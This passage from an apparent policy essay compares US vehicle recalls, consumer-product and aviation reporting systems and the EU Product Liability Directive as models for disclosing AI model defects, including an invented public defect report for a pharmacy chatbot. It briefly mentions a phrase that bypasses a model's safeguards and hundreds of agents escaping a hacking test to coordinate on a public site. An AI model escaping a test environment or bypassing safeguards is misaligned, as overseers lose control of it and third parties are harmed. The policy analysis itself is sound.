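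The last step is the remedy. U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* requires the manufacturer to repair the vehicle, replace it or give a refund, without charge, when the owner brings it in. The manufacturer then reports each quarter how many vehicles it has fixed and how many it could not reach. The 2020 edition of the rules requires six of these reports, or fewer if the company fixes every vehicle sooner. If too few owners respond, NHTSA can order another round of letters.

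### What the public can read

Anyone can search NHTSA's online database by manufacturer, model or year and find drivers' complaints, past investigations, the manufacturer's communications and any recalls. A 2012 law also required recall information to be searchable by vehicle identification number, so that a used-car buyer can check a particular car.

Publication helps people who can't be reached by letter. A carmaker can use registration records to find owners, but the developer of the model behind the pharmacy's chat assistant has no list of the pharmacy's customers. A public notice naming the model and the products known to use it would be one of the few ways to reach them.

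Naming the company in public also lets outsiders check whether it obeys the law, which is hard to do with California's confidential AI reports. With a vehicle recall, a journalist can count the working days between the date the company decided there was a defect and the date it filed.

The best evidence that the name itself matters comes from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees household goods. Under section 6(b) of its governing law, the CPSC must usually give a manufacturer 15 days' notice before it identifies a product, and the manufacturer can object or go to court. NHTSA has no such restriction. Furbush describes the case of the Rock 'N Play, an inclined infant sleeper made by Fisher-Price and associated with dozens of deaths. The CPSC knew of deaths, but at first it could warn parents only about inclined sleepers in general. Then some of its data reached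 *Consumer Reports* by accident, and the magazine published an article on the deaths. The CPSC told Fisher-Price that it intended to name the product. On the day it did so, in April 2019, Fisher-Price announced a recall.

This is one case, and the article and the threat of publication may have mattered as much as the announcement. But all three involved the product's name, and the general warning had not produced a recall. David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA, told Congress that his agency could call for the recall of millions of deadly Takata airbags because it was free to share what it knew. Nancy Nord, a former acting chair of the CPSC, disagrees that section 6(b) lets companies control what the agency says. The provision's supporters add that the delay protects companies from inaccurate accusations. That concern is serious when the regulator makes the accusation, but it matters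 less for a Part 573 report, in which the manufacturer usually identifies the defect.

### Early warnings after Ford and Firestone

A defect report arrives only after someone has decided there is a defect. In 2000 it emerged that Firestone tyres were failing on Ford Explorers and that many people had died before NHTSA opened an investigation. Until then, according to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting, Foreign Defect Reporting, and Motor Vehicle and Equipment Recall* (2012), the agency had depended mainly on drivers' complaints and manufacturers' technical bulletins. These had not given it enough information to identify the fault. In November 2000, Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act.

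Under this law, larger manufacturers send NHTSA data every quarter, whether or not they think anything is wrong. For makers of cars and other light vehicles, the threshold in NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* is 5,000 vehicles a year. Smaller manufacturers mostly report only claims that involve a death. The quarterly figures are due 60 days after the quarter ends. Copies of field reports, in which a company's staff or fleet customers describe a problem, are due 15 days later.

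NHTSA publishes some of these data and keeps the rest confidential:

| What a large carmaker sends each quarter | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|
| Number of vehicles produced, by model and year | Yes, for cars and other light vehicles |
| Each claim or notice of a death or injury | Generally yes, without the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number |
| Number of property damage claims | Generally yes |
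| Number of complaints customers made to the company | No |
| Number of warranty claims | No |
| Number of field reports, and copies of some of them | No |

The advocacy group Public Citizen challenged an earlier version of the confidentiality rule in court. In 2006 a federal judge accepted that NHTSA could treat whole categories of data as confidential, but sent the rule back because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment. NHTSA adopted much the same categories in 2007. It reasoned that publishing the data was likely to harm the companies competitively. For complaints, warranty claims and field reports, it also reasoned that publication was likely to make such information harder for the government to obtain.

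Vehicle law is therefore less open than its admirers sometimes suggest. The data most likely to reveal a fault early, such as a rise in warranty claims for one component, go only to the regulator. Even so, a death or injury enters the public data once somebody makes a claim about it, whether or not the manufacturer agrees that its product was to blame. AI law lacks this feature, and in a case like the Hugging Face breach, California's AI law requires the developer to judge the event first. A quarterly duty modelled on the TREAD Act would instead require the developer to report how many claims of death or injury it had received and which version of the model each one concerned.

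### Recalls of software

Tesla's recall of Autopilot in December 2023 shows that public recalls can work for software as well as for parts such as tyres and brakes, even when the fault is hard to identify precisely.

Autosteer, part of Autopilot, steers the car while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. In August 2021 NHTSA began to investigate eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas that were using Autosteer. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reported that NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which drivers or others alleged that Autopilot was in use, and concentrated on 322. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", rather than as bad code. On this precedent, a developer whose chatbot was easy to misuse could not reply that the software had done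 what its designers intended.

The recall covered 2,031,220 cars. Tesla's remedy was an online update that added more prominent alerts and eventually suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. According to the chronology, Tesla decided on the recall on 5 December, filed it five working days later, on 12 December, and planned to send letters to owners on 10 February, 60 days after filing. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as remedied, or nearly 99%. Few recalls that require a garage visit could come close to that rate, and developers who run their models on their own servers should find it even easier to achieve.

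The chronology also shows the weakness of a duty that begins with the company's own decision. More than two years passed between the start of the investigation and the recall. Tesla stated in its report that it agreed to the recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", which may reassure companies that fear a public report will read as a confession.

Waymo's driverless taxis are closer to a hosted AI model, because the company owns every vehicle and never sells the software to the passenger. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how its cars could drive at speed into closed construction zones on freeways. The public can follow the whole sequence:

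- On 11 and 19 April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall.
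- Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo updated the software on all the affected vehicles that could drive without a human. The recall covered 3,871 units.

Waymo's original report was dated 12 June, four working days after the decision. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged it by letter and told Waymo that the information "is being made available to the public". The public version is now dated 2 July because Waymo updated the report as it learned more.

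An earlier recall that spring followed an incident involving one car. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied taxi detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo restricted where its fleet could go in bad weather that same day and decided on a recall four days later, before it had a permanent fix. NHTSA (2026) told the company to file an amended report once it could describe the fix. The recall report mentions no injury. California's AI law would not normally require a developer to report a loss of control this harmless.

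Waymo sent no letters to owners in either recall because it owns the cars itself. Passengers and other drivers could learn of the fault only from the public report or press coverage. The same would be true of a model that people use through a website or an app, since they don't own a copy. If AI law adopted recall law's letters to owners but kept the defect report confidential, the people exposed to a hosted model might hear nothing. This is perhaps the best argument for making the report public.

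### Naming companies after individual crashes

Defect reports can take months, so NHTSA has also collected reports of individual crashes. Its Standing General Order 2021-01, issued in June 2021, applied to carmakers and to companies that operate automated vehicles. They had to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that controls both steering and speed, had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA published the reports in a table that named the company beside each crash, without requiring proof that the software had caused it.

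A company could ask NHTSA to withhold three details that an outside engineer would want: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The published data could therefore show that a company's cars had been in a crash without showing much about why.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed the order to reduce the burden on industry. Companies now had five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They no longer had to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they had to report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if the property damage was likely to exceed $1,000. But NHTSA continued to publish the companies' names.

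### Proposals to recall AI products

Nathan Calvin compared a single event, the Hugging Face breach, with a lettuce recall. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) applies the idea of a recall to a whole class of product, AI companion bots, which simulate friendship or romance. It calls these bots a public health problem with three layers of harm: they lack guardrails, their design is addictive, and they may disrupt the development of social skills, particularly in children. Most legislation deals only with the first. Bills that deal with all three meet resistance because they get called bans.

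Brookings argues that the proposed laws on companion chatbots for children are really recalls. They would take these bots off the market until the companies had redesigned them to meet safety standards, much as other regulators do with unsafe drugs, medical devices and cars. They would not ban AI chatbots in general. Brookings concedes that most recalls are voluntary and says that the power to order one works mainly by changing incentives. At present, a company that made its bot less engaging for safety would lose users to its rivals. A recall regime would create a "safety floor" that applied to all of them.

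The argument about competition applies well to disclosure. A developer that published its defects while its rivals kept quiet would look like the least safe company in the market, and requiring every developer to disclose removes that disadvantage. The comparison with cars is weaker in other respects. A vehicle recall concerns a specific fault in specific products, and the manufacturer doesn't need NHTSA's approval before selling a new model. Brookings wants companies to prove that their products are safe before selling them, with recalls as the urgent measure for bots already in use, which is closer to how regulators treat medicines. Someone could support public defect reports for AI without supporting a requirement to prove safety before sale, and could also doubt that "recall" is the right word for removing a category of product whose individual faults nobody has yet identified.

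### A public defect report on a language model

The Part 573 form needs little change to fit a language model. Suppose the model behind the pharmacy's chat assistant has started leaving out warnings about dangerous drug combinations because of a fault in the model itself, and its developer files the report. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example of a public entry |
|---|---|
| Company | Example Labs, Inc. |
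| Model and versions | Model E, versions 4.2 and 4.3, in use since 3 March. Weights not available for download. |
| Why these versions | An update on 3 March shortened answers to health questions. Version 4.1 does not have the fault. |
| Products affected | 340 business customers, including 12 pharmacy and health services (list attached) |
| Number of people exposed | About 900,000 users asked a question about medicines in this period. |
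| How often it fails | Missed a necessary warning in 6% of 5,000 test questions, against 0.4% for version 4.1 |
| Defect and risk | When a user asks for a brief answer, the model may say that two medicines are safe together when they are not. This could cause serious illness or death. |
| Chronology | 9 April: a pharmacy reports that a customer fell ill. 14 April: a second complaint. 16 April: staff reproduce the fault. 20 April: the safety committee decides that it is a defect. |
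| Remedy | Version 4.4 replaces both versions from 22 April. Until then, the model refers all questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist. |
| Notices | Email to business customers on 20 April, with a text for them to send to their users. Notice in the developer's own app on 21 April. |
| Information withheld | Exact wording of the test questions, until 22 May |

Some fields in a recall report would need new definitions for AI models. NHTSA asks what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect, and both Tesla and Waymo answered 100%, because every car ran the same software. That figure would be just as uninformative for a language model. Readers need to know how often the model fails, on what kind of question, and compared with what. The number of vehicles also has no direct equivalent, because one copy of a model can serve millions of people, so the number of users or conversations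 would be a better measure of exposure.

The version numbers have a precedent in an earlier Waymo recall concerning school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* defined the recalled product as the software released from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November. This approach works when an update introduced the fault, as in the invented case, but is harder to apply when a model has always given some bad answers. All language models make mistakes, and there is no agreed error rate above which an ordinary weakness becomes a defect. The form could record whether a weakness was judged to be a defect, and why, but it could not supply the standard for deciding.

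A developer also cannot update every copy of an open-weight model the way Waymo updated its taxis. It can publish a corrected version and a warning, but the copies that other people have downloaded will keep working as before. The developer would have to state this in the remedy field. Public notice is even more important for these models because the developer may not know who is running them.

### Trade secrets and attackers

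The main objection to public reports is that they would expose trade secrets or show attackers what to exploit. Vehicle law protects trade secrets by allowing parts of a document to be redacted before it is published. Under the current procedure, set out in NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information*, a company that wants something kept secret must bracket it, submit a second copy without it, explain why the information qualifies and say how long it should stay secret. A company official certifies the claim under penalty of perjury. NHTSA publishes the redacted copy, and its chief counsel decides whether the withheld information should remain confidential.

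The chief counsel can accept a confidentiality claim for trade secrets and for information whose release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for NHTSA to obtain such material in future. Information that a company volunteered and does not normally release can also qualify, as can anything covered by another exemption in the federal freedom of information law. Vague claims may fail. If the chief counsel refuses a claim, the company normally has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration before the material becomes public. NHTSA's head can still release information that qualifies if that would help to notify owners or carry out a recall, usually after giving the company 20 working days' notice.

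A developer could use such a procedure to protect its training methods, its source code and the details of its unreleased models. It would find it much harder to hide its name, the version number or the danger to users, because an AI law could require these in every public report, as Part 573 does for cars. The published vehicle reports suggest that companies reveal little. The space for the cause of the defect is empty in both of Waymo's 2026 reports and marked "not reported" in Tesla's. A rival who read them would learn what the cars did wrong but not how the software works. Leaving out the cause also limits what other companies can learn from the reports.

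The risk of helping attackers is harder to address, and vehicle law offers less guidance on it. None of NHTSA's grounds for secrecy specifically covers information that would help someone misuse a product, so a company would have to rely on one of the general exemptions. This has probably mattered little for the recalls described here, since knowing that a Waymo taxi may drive into a construction zone is of little use to a criminal. But a description of a language model's fault can be enough to let someone exploit it, for example if a certain phrase bypasses the model's safeguards.

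An AI law would therefore need an explicit ground for withholding the method, but not for withholding the company's name, the versions affected or the harm. OpenAI made roughly this distinction in July, when it publicly named itself and reported the software flaws to the company that could fix them. For a hosted model, the secrecy could end soon after the fix, which can be quick. Waymo updated its fleet in two weeks. For an open-weight model, there may never be a safe time to end it, because the phrase will keep working on every copy that hasn't been replaced. A regulator would then have to weigh the risk to users who don't know about the fault against the risk of telling people who would exploit it.

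## The case for reporting in confidence

A regulator can weigh those risks only if somebody tells it about the fault. Supporters of confidential reporting argue that a company will report sooner, and on weaker evidence, if it expects the report to stay private. American law already relies on this argument for household goods and aviation. Makers of household goods report suspected hazards to a regulator that can fine them but must usually keep the reports private. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a government body that cannot punish anyone. The reporting duties in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act resemble the arrangement for household goods.

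### Suspected hazards in household goods

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies to manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers. Under the text on govinfo, the federal government's publications site, a company must immediately inform the CPSC when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product

- breaches a safety rule,
- has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or
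- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

In its guidance for businesses, the CPSC interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether its information is reportable may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the CPSC presumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have revealed. The duty to report applies even if the product has not hurt anyone.

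A toymaker must report information that merely suggests a defect, whereas a carmaker can wait until it has decided that a defect exists. The CPSC advises companies, "when in doubt, report". Many of these reports require no action, because CPSC staff conclude that the defect does not create a substantial hazard. If the CPSC published every report with the company's name, it would regularly frighten people away from safe products, and companies would have a reason to wait until they were sure.

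An early trigger would suit language models, whose developers receive many complaints that may or may not point to a fault in the model. In the invented pharmacy case, a rule like section 15(b) would have required a report by 17 April at the latest, the day after staff reproduced the fault. The vehicle rule, which counts from the safety committee's decision, would have given the developer until 27 April.

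Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. According to a 2026 legal guide on Mondaq, the CPSC oversees thousands of product types, and its latest budget request would pay for only 459 full-time employees, down from about 545 two years earlier. It uses company reports to help make up for its small staff. An AI regulator would probably depend on companies even more, because much of the evidence about a model's behaviour is in the developer's logs.

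A confidential system can still punish companies severely. In August 2026, a treadmill company agreed to pay $16.875 million to settle charges that it had failed to report a fall hazard immediately (CPSC, *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, 2026). By comparison, the maximum penalty under California's AI law is $1 million per violation.

However, confidentiality makes it harder for companies in a supply chain to find out whether a hazard has already been reported. A retailer does not have to report a hazard if it knows that another company has already told the CPSC enough about it. But the confidentiality rules generally prevent the CPSC from confirming this, so the retailer has to ask the other companies itself. If AI law copied these confidentiality rules, a software firm that suspected a fault in its chat assistant could not find out from the regulator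 whether the model's developer had already reported it.

### When the CPSC can name the manufacturer

Section 6(b) of the Act, also on govinfo, gives section 15(b) reports more protection than other information the CPSC holds. The CPSC may disclose such a report only if one of these conditions applies:

- It has issued a formal complaint alleging that the product is a substantial hazard.
- It has accepted a written settlement that provides a remedy.
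- The company that filed the report agrees.
- It publishes a finding that public health and safety requires disclosure with less than the usual 15 days' notice.

These conditions do not apply if the CPSC has gone to court over an imminently hazardous product or has reasonable cause to believe the product violates a safety rule.

If the manufacturer claims that a document is inaccurate and the CPSC still wants to publish it, the CPSC must normally give at least five more days' notice beyond the initial 15. The manufacturer can use that time to ask a federal court to stop publication. The court can block publication if the CPSC failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that the information was accurate and that disclosing it was fair. If the CPSC publishes something misleading that damages a company's reputation, it must issue a retraction with equivalent publicity.

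The exception for products that breach a safety rule is of little use for new kinds of product. Furbush explains in an article for the National Association of Attorneys General that when Fisher-Price launched the Rock 'N Play in 2009, no other inclined sleepers were on the market and the CPSC had no rule for them. Language models also lack a comparable set of mandatory safety standards. If AI law copied section 6(b) word for word, nearly every model would have the fullest protection.

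CPSC officials disagree about how much the section restricts them. Crowell & Moring's *New Bills Seek to Repeal Controversial Provision of Product Safety Act* quotes Robert Adler, the acting chairman in 2021, who called it an "information muzzle". Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Jan Schakowsky have twice introduced a bill to repeal it. Schakowsky's office argues that the section leads to generic, confusing warnings. It says most consumers did not realise that the warnings about inclined sleepers mainly concerned the Rock 'N Play, which has since been linked to at least 100 infant deaths. Peter Feldman, a later acting chairman, took the opposite view, and a CPSC statement on his record denies that the agency operates under a "gag rule", citing a record number of warnings it issued without the manufacturer's agreement. In August 2025 the CPSC dropped a plan, first published in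 2014, to rewrite its disclosure rules, according to PolicyRisk's *CPSC Shelves Plans to Tweak Consumer Safety Info Rules* (2025).

Both accounts could be accurate. The fourth condition lets the CPSC act quickly, and how often it does so seems to depend on who is in charge. That is a weakness in any system that lets a regulator keep companies' names private, because consumers cannot tell whether the regulator has no serious reports or has chosen not to publish them.

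### Complaints on SaferProducts.gov

Since 2008 the same Act has required a public database of complaints, which the CPSC runs at SaferProducts.gov. Consumers, health professionals, child care providers, emergency services and government agencies can report harm, or a risk of harm, from a product. The report must describe the product and the harm and identify the manufacturer or brand owner. The sender must give contact details, which the CPSC does not publish, and confirm that the report is true as far as they know.

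The CPSC normally sends the report to the manufacturer within five business days and publishes it within another ten. The manufacturer can add a comment, ask the CPSC to remove trade secrets or argue that the report is materially inaccurate. A claim of inaccuracy can delay publication by up to five days, after which the CPSC must correct, reject or publish the report. The restrictions in section 6(b) do not apply to these reports. The database must warn readers that the CPSC does not guarantee their accuracy.

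The same accident can therefore be public if a parent reports it and confidential if the manufacturer does. This difference makes some sense, because the parent has no legal duty to report and has chosen to speak publicly, whereas the law compels the company to hand over information that may turn out to be a false alarm.

A database like this would help less with AI, because the person complaining has to know whom to name. The customer who got bad advice from the pharmacy's chat assistant could name only the pharmacy. The regulator would send the complaint there, and the developer might never see it. For the database to work, the regulator would need its own record of which products run on which models.

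### The Peloton treadmill

Peloton's Tread+ home treadmill could pull people, pets and objects under its rear. CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023) dates the first reports of this to December 2018. Peloton did not tell the CPSC until March 2021, by which time it had more than 150 reports, including 13 injuries and the death of a child. According to Arnold & Porter (2023), the CPSC also alleged that Peloton had moved a warning label to the rear of the machine and considered a design change years before it notified the agency.

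Peloton announced the child's death in March 2021. Less than a month later, in April, the CPSC used its power to publish quickly on health and safety grounds and told families with small children to stop using the treadmill. At least one accident had apparently happened while a parent was running on the machine, so locking it away after use was not enough protection. Section 6(b) required the CPSC to include Peloton's response, so parents read on the same page that the company considered the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and the treadmill safe to use at home. On 5 May, the CPSC and Peloton jointly announced a recall, and the CPSC told owners to contact Peloton for a refund or another remedy.

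It is unclear how much of the delay section 6(b) caused. Senator Blumenthal's office cited reports that Peloton had hindered the CPSC from warning the public. But Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices* (2021) notes that the main facts, including the child's death, were public before the warning. Between Peloton's announcement and the CPSC's warning, section 6(b) can have added a few weeks at most. Even a few weeks matter when children are at risk, but Peloton had already failed to report for more than two years. National Law Review's *Peloton Pays CPSC $19 Million for Failure to Report* attributes $16.025 million of the $19.065 million penalty to late reporting and the rest to distributing treadmills after the recall.

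The case shows two limits of confidentiality, although it does not show that confidentiality caused the injuries. Outsiders could not have noticed that Peloton was failing to report, because they cannot see which companies have filed. If Peloton had reported in early 2019, as the CPSC thought it should have, buyers would still not have known until the CPSC acted or Peloton agreed to publication. The public learned the scale of the problem slowly. The count was 39 incidents in the CPSC's April warning, more than 70 in the May recall and more than 150 in the 2023 settlement, although these figures may not all count the same things.

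### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Pilots have a different reason to stay quiet about mistakes, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend their licences. Since 1975 the FAA has therefore paid for a reporting system that NASA, the space agency, runs on its behalf. NASA does not regulate airlines or pilots. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call this Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a non-regulator. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. The system works like this:

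1. The pilot sends NASA an account of what happened. Air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others in aviation can also file reports. The form has a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read the report. If it describes an accident or a crime, they pass it to the authorities with the name still attached.
3. For any other report, an analyst may phone the pilot to ask for details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy.
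4. The analysts remove the names of people and organisations, including the airline. They also delete or blur dates, times and other details that could reveal who was involved.
5. NASA adds the report to a database that anyone can search, and alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

The pilot has two kinds of protection. Federal regulations prohibit the FAA from using the report to take action against the pilot. If the FAA discovers the mistake in another way, such as from radar data, the pilot can produce the stamped strip and avoid a fine or suspension. This second protection applies only if

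- the pilot did not break the rule deliberately,
- the event did not involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence,
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years, and
- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rules. The pilot is spared the penalty, which is less than full immunity.

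According to Wei and Heim, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports and identified hazards that no other source revealed. They attribute its success to the removal of names, the limits on enforcement, NASA's independence and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

### Accident investigators

Confidentiality in aviation ends when there is an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and publishes a report that names the airline, the manufacturer and the type of aircraft, and gives the probable cause. The NTSB can make recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or change the rules. Its investigations do not determine blame or legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. An injured passenger can sue but has to prove the case with other evidence, which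 may include facts the investigators collected.

The airline and the manufacturer usually take part in the investigation by sending technical staff, though not lawyers. Wei and Heim suggest that companies cooperate partly because it gives them access to information about the accident. The NTSB has already applied this method to automated driving. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB named Uber and cited the company's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing cause, alongside the human operator's inattention.

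The independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach was similar to an NTSB investigation, but it needed OpenAI's permission, while the NTSB can legally demand evidence.

### Three designs for AI

Wei and Heim, researchers at the policy institute RAND, examined incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system in terms of seven choices.

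| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent future harm, or holding companies accountable for past harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outside experts, employees, companies or governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
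| Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone (open), the recipient (confidential) or nobody else (anonymous) |
| What happens next | Sharing the information, publishing it, an audit or regulatory action |

Wei and Heim's main finding is that learning and accountability usually require opposite choices, because a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. A government that wants both may need separate systems, and Wei and Heim do not recommend a single combination. They are more specific about the developer's identity in a longer version of the paper from 2025. They found that most mandatory systems for companies are open or confidential, and that anonymous reports can be less reliable and harder to investigate. Where companies fear lawsuits or competitors, they suggest removing identifying details before sharing a report. This would hide the developer's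 identity from other companies and the public, but not from the authority.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes a hybrid system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Companies would have to report certain incidents, and individuals and groups could report others voluntarily. The public, journalists and watchdog organisations would have their own channel. CSET reviewed incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and concluded that each type of reporting is inadequate alone. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

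CSET proposes that companies report a standard set of information to an independent outside body, but its executive summary does not specify whether the developer's name would be public. Two parts of the proposal would probably reveal names. Journalists who submit incident reports are likely to have published the company's name already. CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant AI incidents, and if that agency followed the NTSB's example, it would name the company.

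Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford University put more emphasis on incentives. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, they reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems. They would require developers to report a narrow set of severe events at first, and would accept voluntary reports of lesser ones from product makers and users. Developers that reported promptly and openly would be safe from punitive enforcement unless they had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. They would also get benefits in return, such as access to combined industry data or technical support. Where possible, reports would go through existing agencies, so a report of a fault in an AI medical device would go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

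Under this plan, the authorities would know which developer each mandatory report concerned, and the public would have access to anonymised data. Gailmard and colleagues do not say whether "anonymised" means removing the developer's name or only the names of individuals, and the difference matters. They base the plan partly on the FDA's public database of side effects, which researchers use to look for links between specific drugs and illnesses. Researchers could not do this if the FDA removed the names of the drugs. A public AI database without the names of models would show that chat assistants sometimes give dangerous medical advice, but not whether most cases involved one version of one model.

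As a compromise, the regulator could publish a code for each model instead of its name. Researchers could then see that "model 17" accounted for an unusual number of complaints and ask the regulator to investigate. The code would help a pharmacy decide whether to stop using its chat assistant only if the regulator told the pharmacy which model the code stood for.

### Pilots and companies

Most people who use aviation as a model for AI reporting have the ASRS in mind. It takes reports from individuals, but AI reports would come mainly from companies, so confidentiality would protect a different kind of conduct. A pilot who climbs to the wrong altitude makes the mistake within seconds and may lose a livelihood over it, while a company makes decisions over months with advice from lawyers and safety committees. Peloton allegedly considered a redesign years before it told the regulator about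 the hazard. The ASRS would not excuse a pilot who knowingly broke a rule, and a company could often struggle to show that its conduct was inadvertent.

Companies also have more to gain from withholding information. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join a voluntary system, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied the ASRS and asked NASA to run the new system, only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Trade unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Wei and Heim also worry that if an AI regulator had the kind of close relationship with developers that the FAA has with airlines, it could end up serving the companies it oversees.

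Anonymizing reports is harder when there are few companies. Thousands of aircraft fly each day, so an account of a wrong altitude could concern almost any airline. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a report that hundreds of agents had escaped from a hacking test and coordinated on a message board would point to one of them, even without a name. NASA's analysts could make the details vaguer, but other developers would need those details to prevent similar incidents.

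The aviation model fits better if the people reporting are the developers' employees. An engineer who saw the early warning signs at OpenAI, for example, could have reported them to a neutral body, which could have alerted other developers without naming anyone. But a promise not to suspend licences would do little for software engineers, who have no government licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer than the regulator. They would need anonymity and protection from dismissal.

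The analogy with aviation is weakest when somebody has been harmed. The ASRS can remove the airline's name from reports of minor mistakes because there are other ways to find out who was flying. Every aircraft has a registration mark, air traffic controllers know which flight is where, and the NTSB names the operator after an accident. The agents on DseWiki carried no reliable mark of this kind, and the site's moderator had no official record to consult. If an AI version of the ASRS had received a report about them from OpenAI and removed the company's name, the report would not have helped the moderator find out whom to contact.

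## The case for giving injured people a right to learn who made the system

Anonymised reports may be enough for a regulator or another developer, but an injured person seeking compensation eventually has to name the company they are suing. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, lists "No identifiable liable party after agent harm" as a highly severe failure.

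The injured person arguably has the strongest claim to know the developer's name. They have already been harmed, and they need the name while there is still time to sue and the records still exist. A disclosure duty owed to them would not depend on a regulator's decision to publish. It would also avoid much of the damage that supporters of confidential reporting fear, because only the injured person would have to be told. A developer that nobody can identify pays for none of the harm its models do, so it has less financial reason to prevent more.

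Neither European nor American law quite gives injured people a right to learn who made the system. They usually find out while claiming compensation, by pressuring companies they can already identify.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for the damage their defective products cause, even if they took every care. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

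The Directive explicitly counts software as a product. According to its introductory recitals, this includes software used over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. So Hugging Face, as a company, could not use this law, and neither could a shopper who only lost money because a shop's chatbot misstated the refund policy.

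A foundation model inside a chat assistant would normally be a component. If a fault in the model makes the assistant defective, the injured person can claim the whole loss from the assistant's manufacturer or from the model's developer. When either company is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too.

Article 8 comes closest to an identification duty. An injured person who cannot identify a liable company in the EU can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within one month becomes liable itself, whereas the 1985 law allowed "a reasonable time". The rule needs no regulator to enforce it, because a distributor that stays silent may have to pay for the damage. But the distributor has to name only one company, which need not be the developer.

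Once a case is in court, Article 9 lets the injured person demand relevant evidence from the defendant. They must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Under the recitals, claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show this difficulty. The defendant can rebut these presumptions, and they help only claimants who have already identified a company to sue.

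The Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a software firm builds a hobbyist's free model into a commercial chat assistant, the firm, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's faults. If someone runs the same model at home and it harms another person, the injured person may have no manufacturer to claim from. Supplying free software still counts as commercial if the supplier takes personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear how courts would treat a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its other services.

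These rules work best when the injured person has dealt with somebody in the supply chain. DseWiki's moderator had no distributor to ask, because nobody had supplied the site with agents. The Directive helps people in that position by starting the three-year limit for suing only when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. But a separate limit, normally ten years, runs from the day the product reached the market or entered service, even if nobody has found the maker. A company also escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, as OpenAI might argue about an agent it was only testing.

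### Which countries have adopted it

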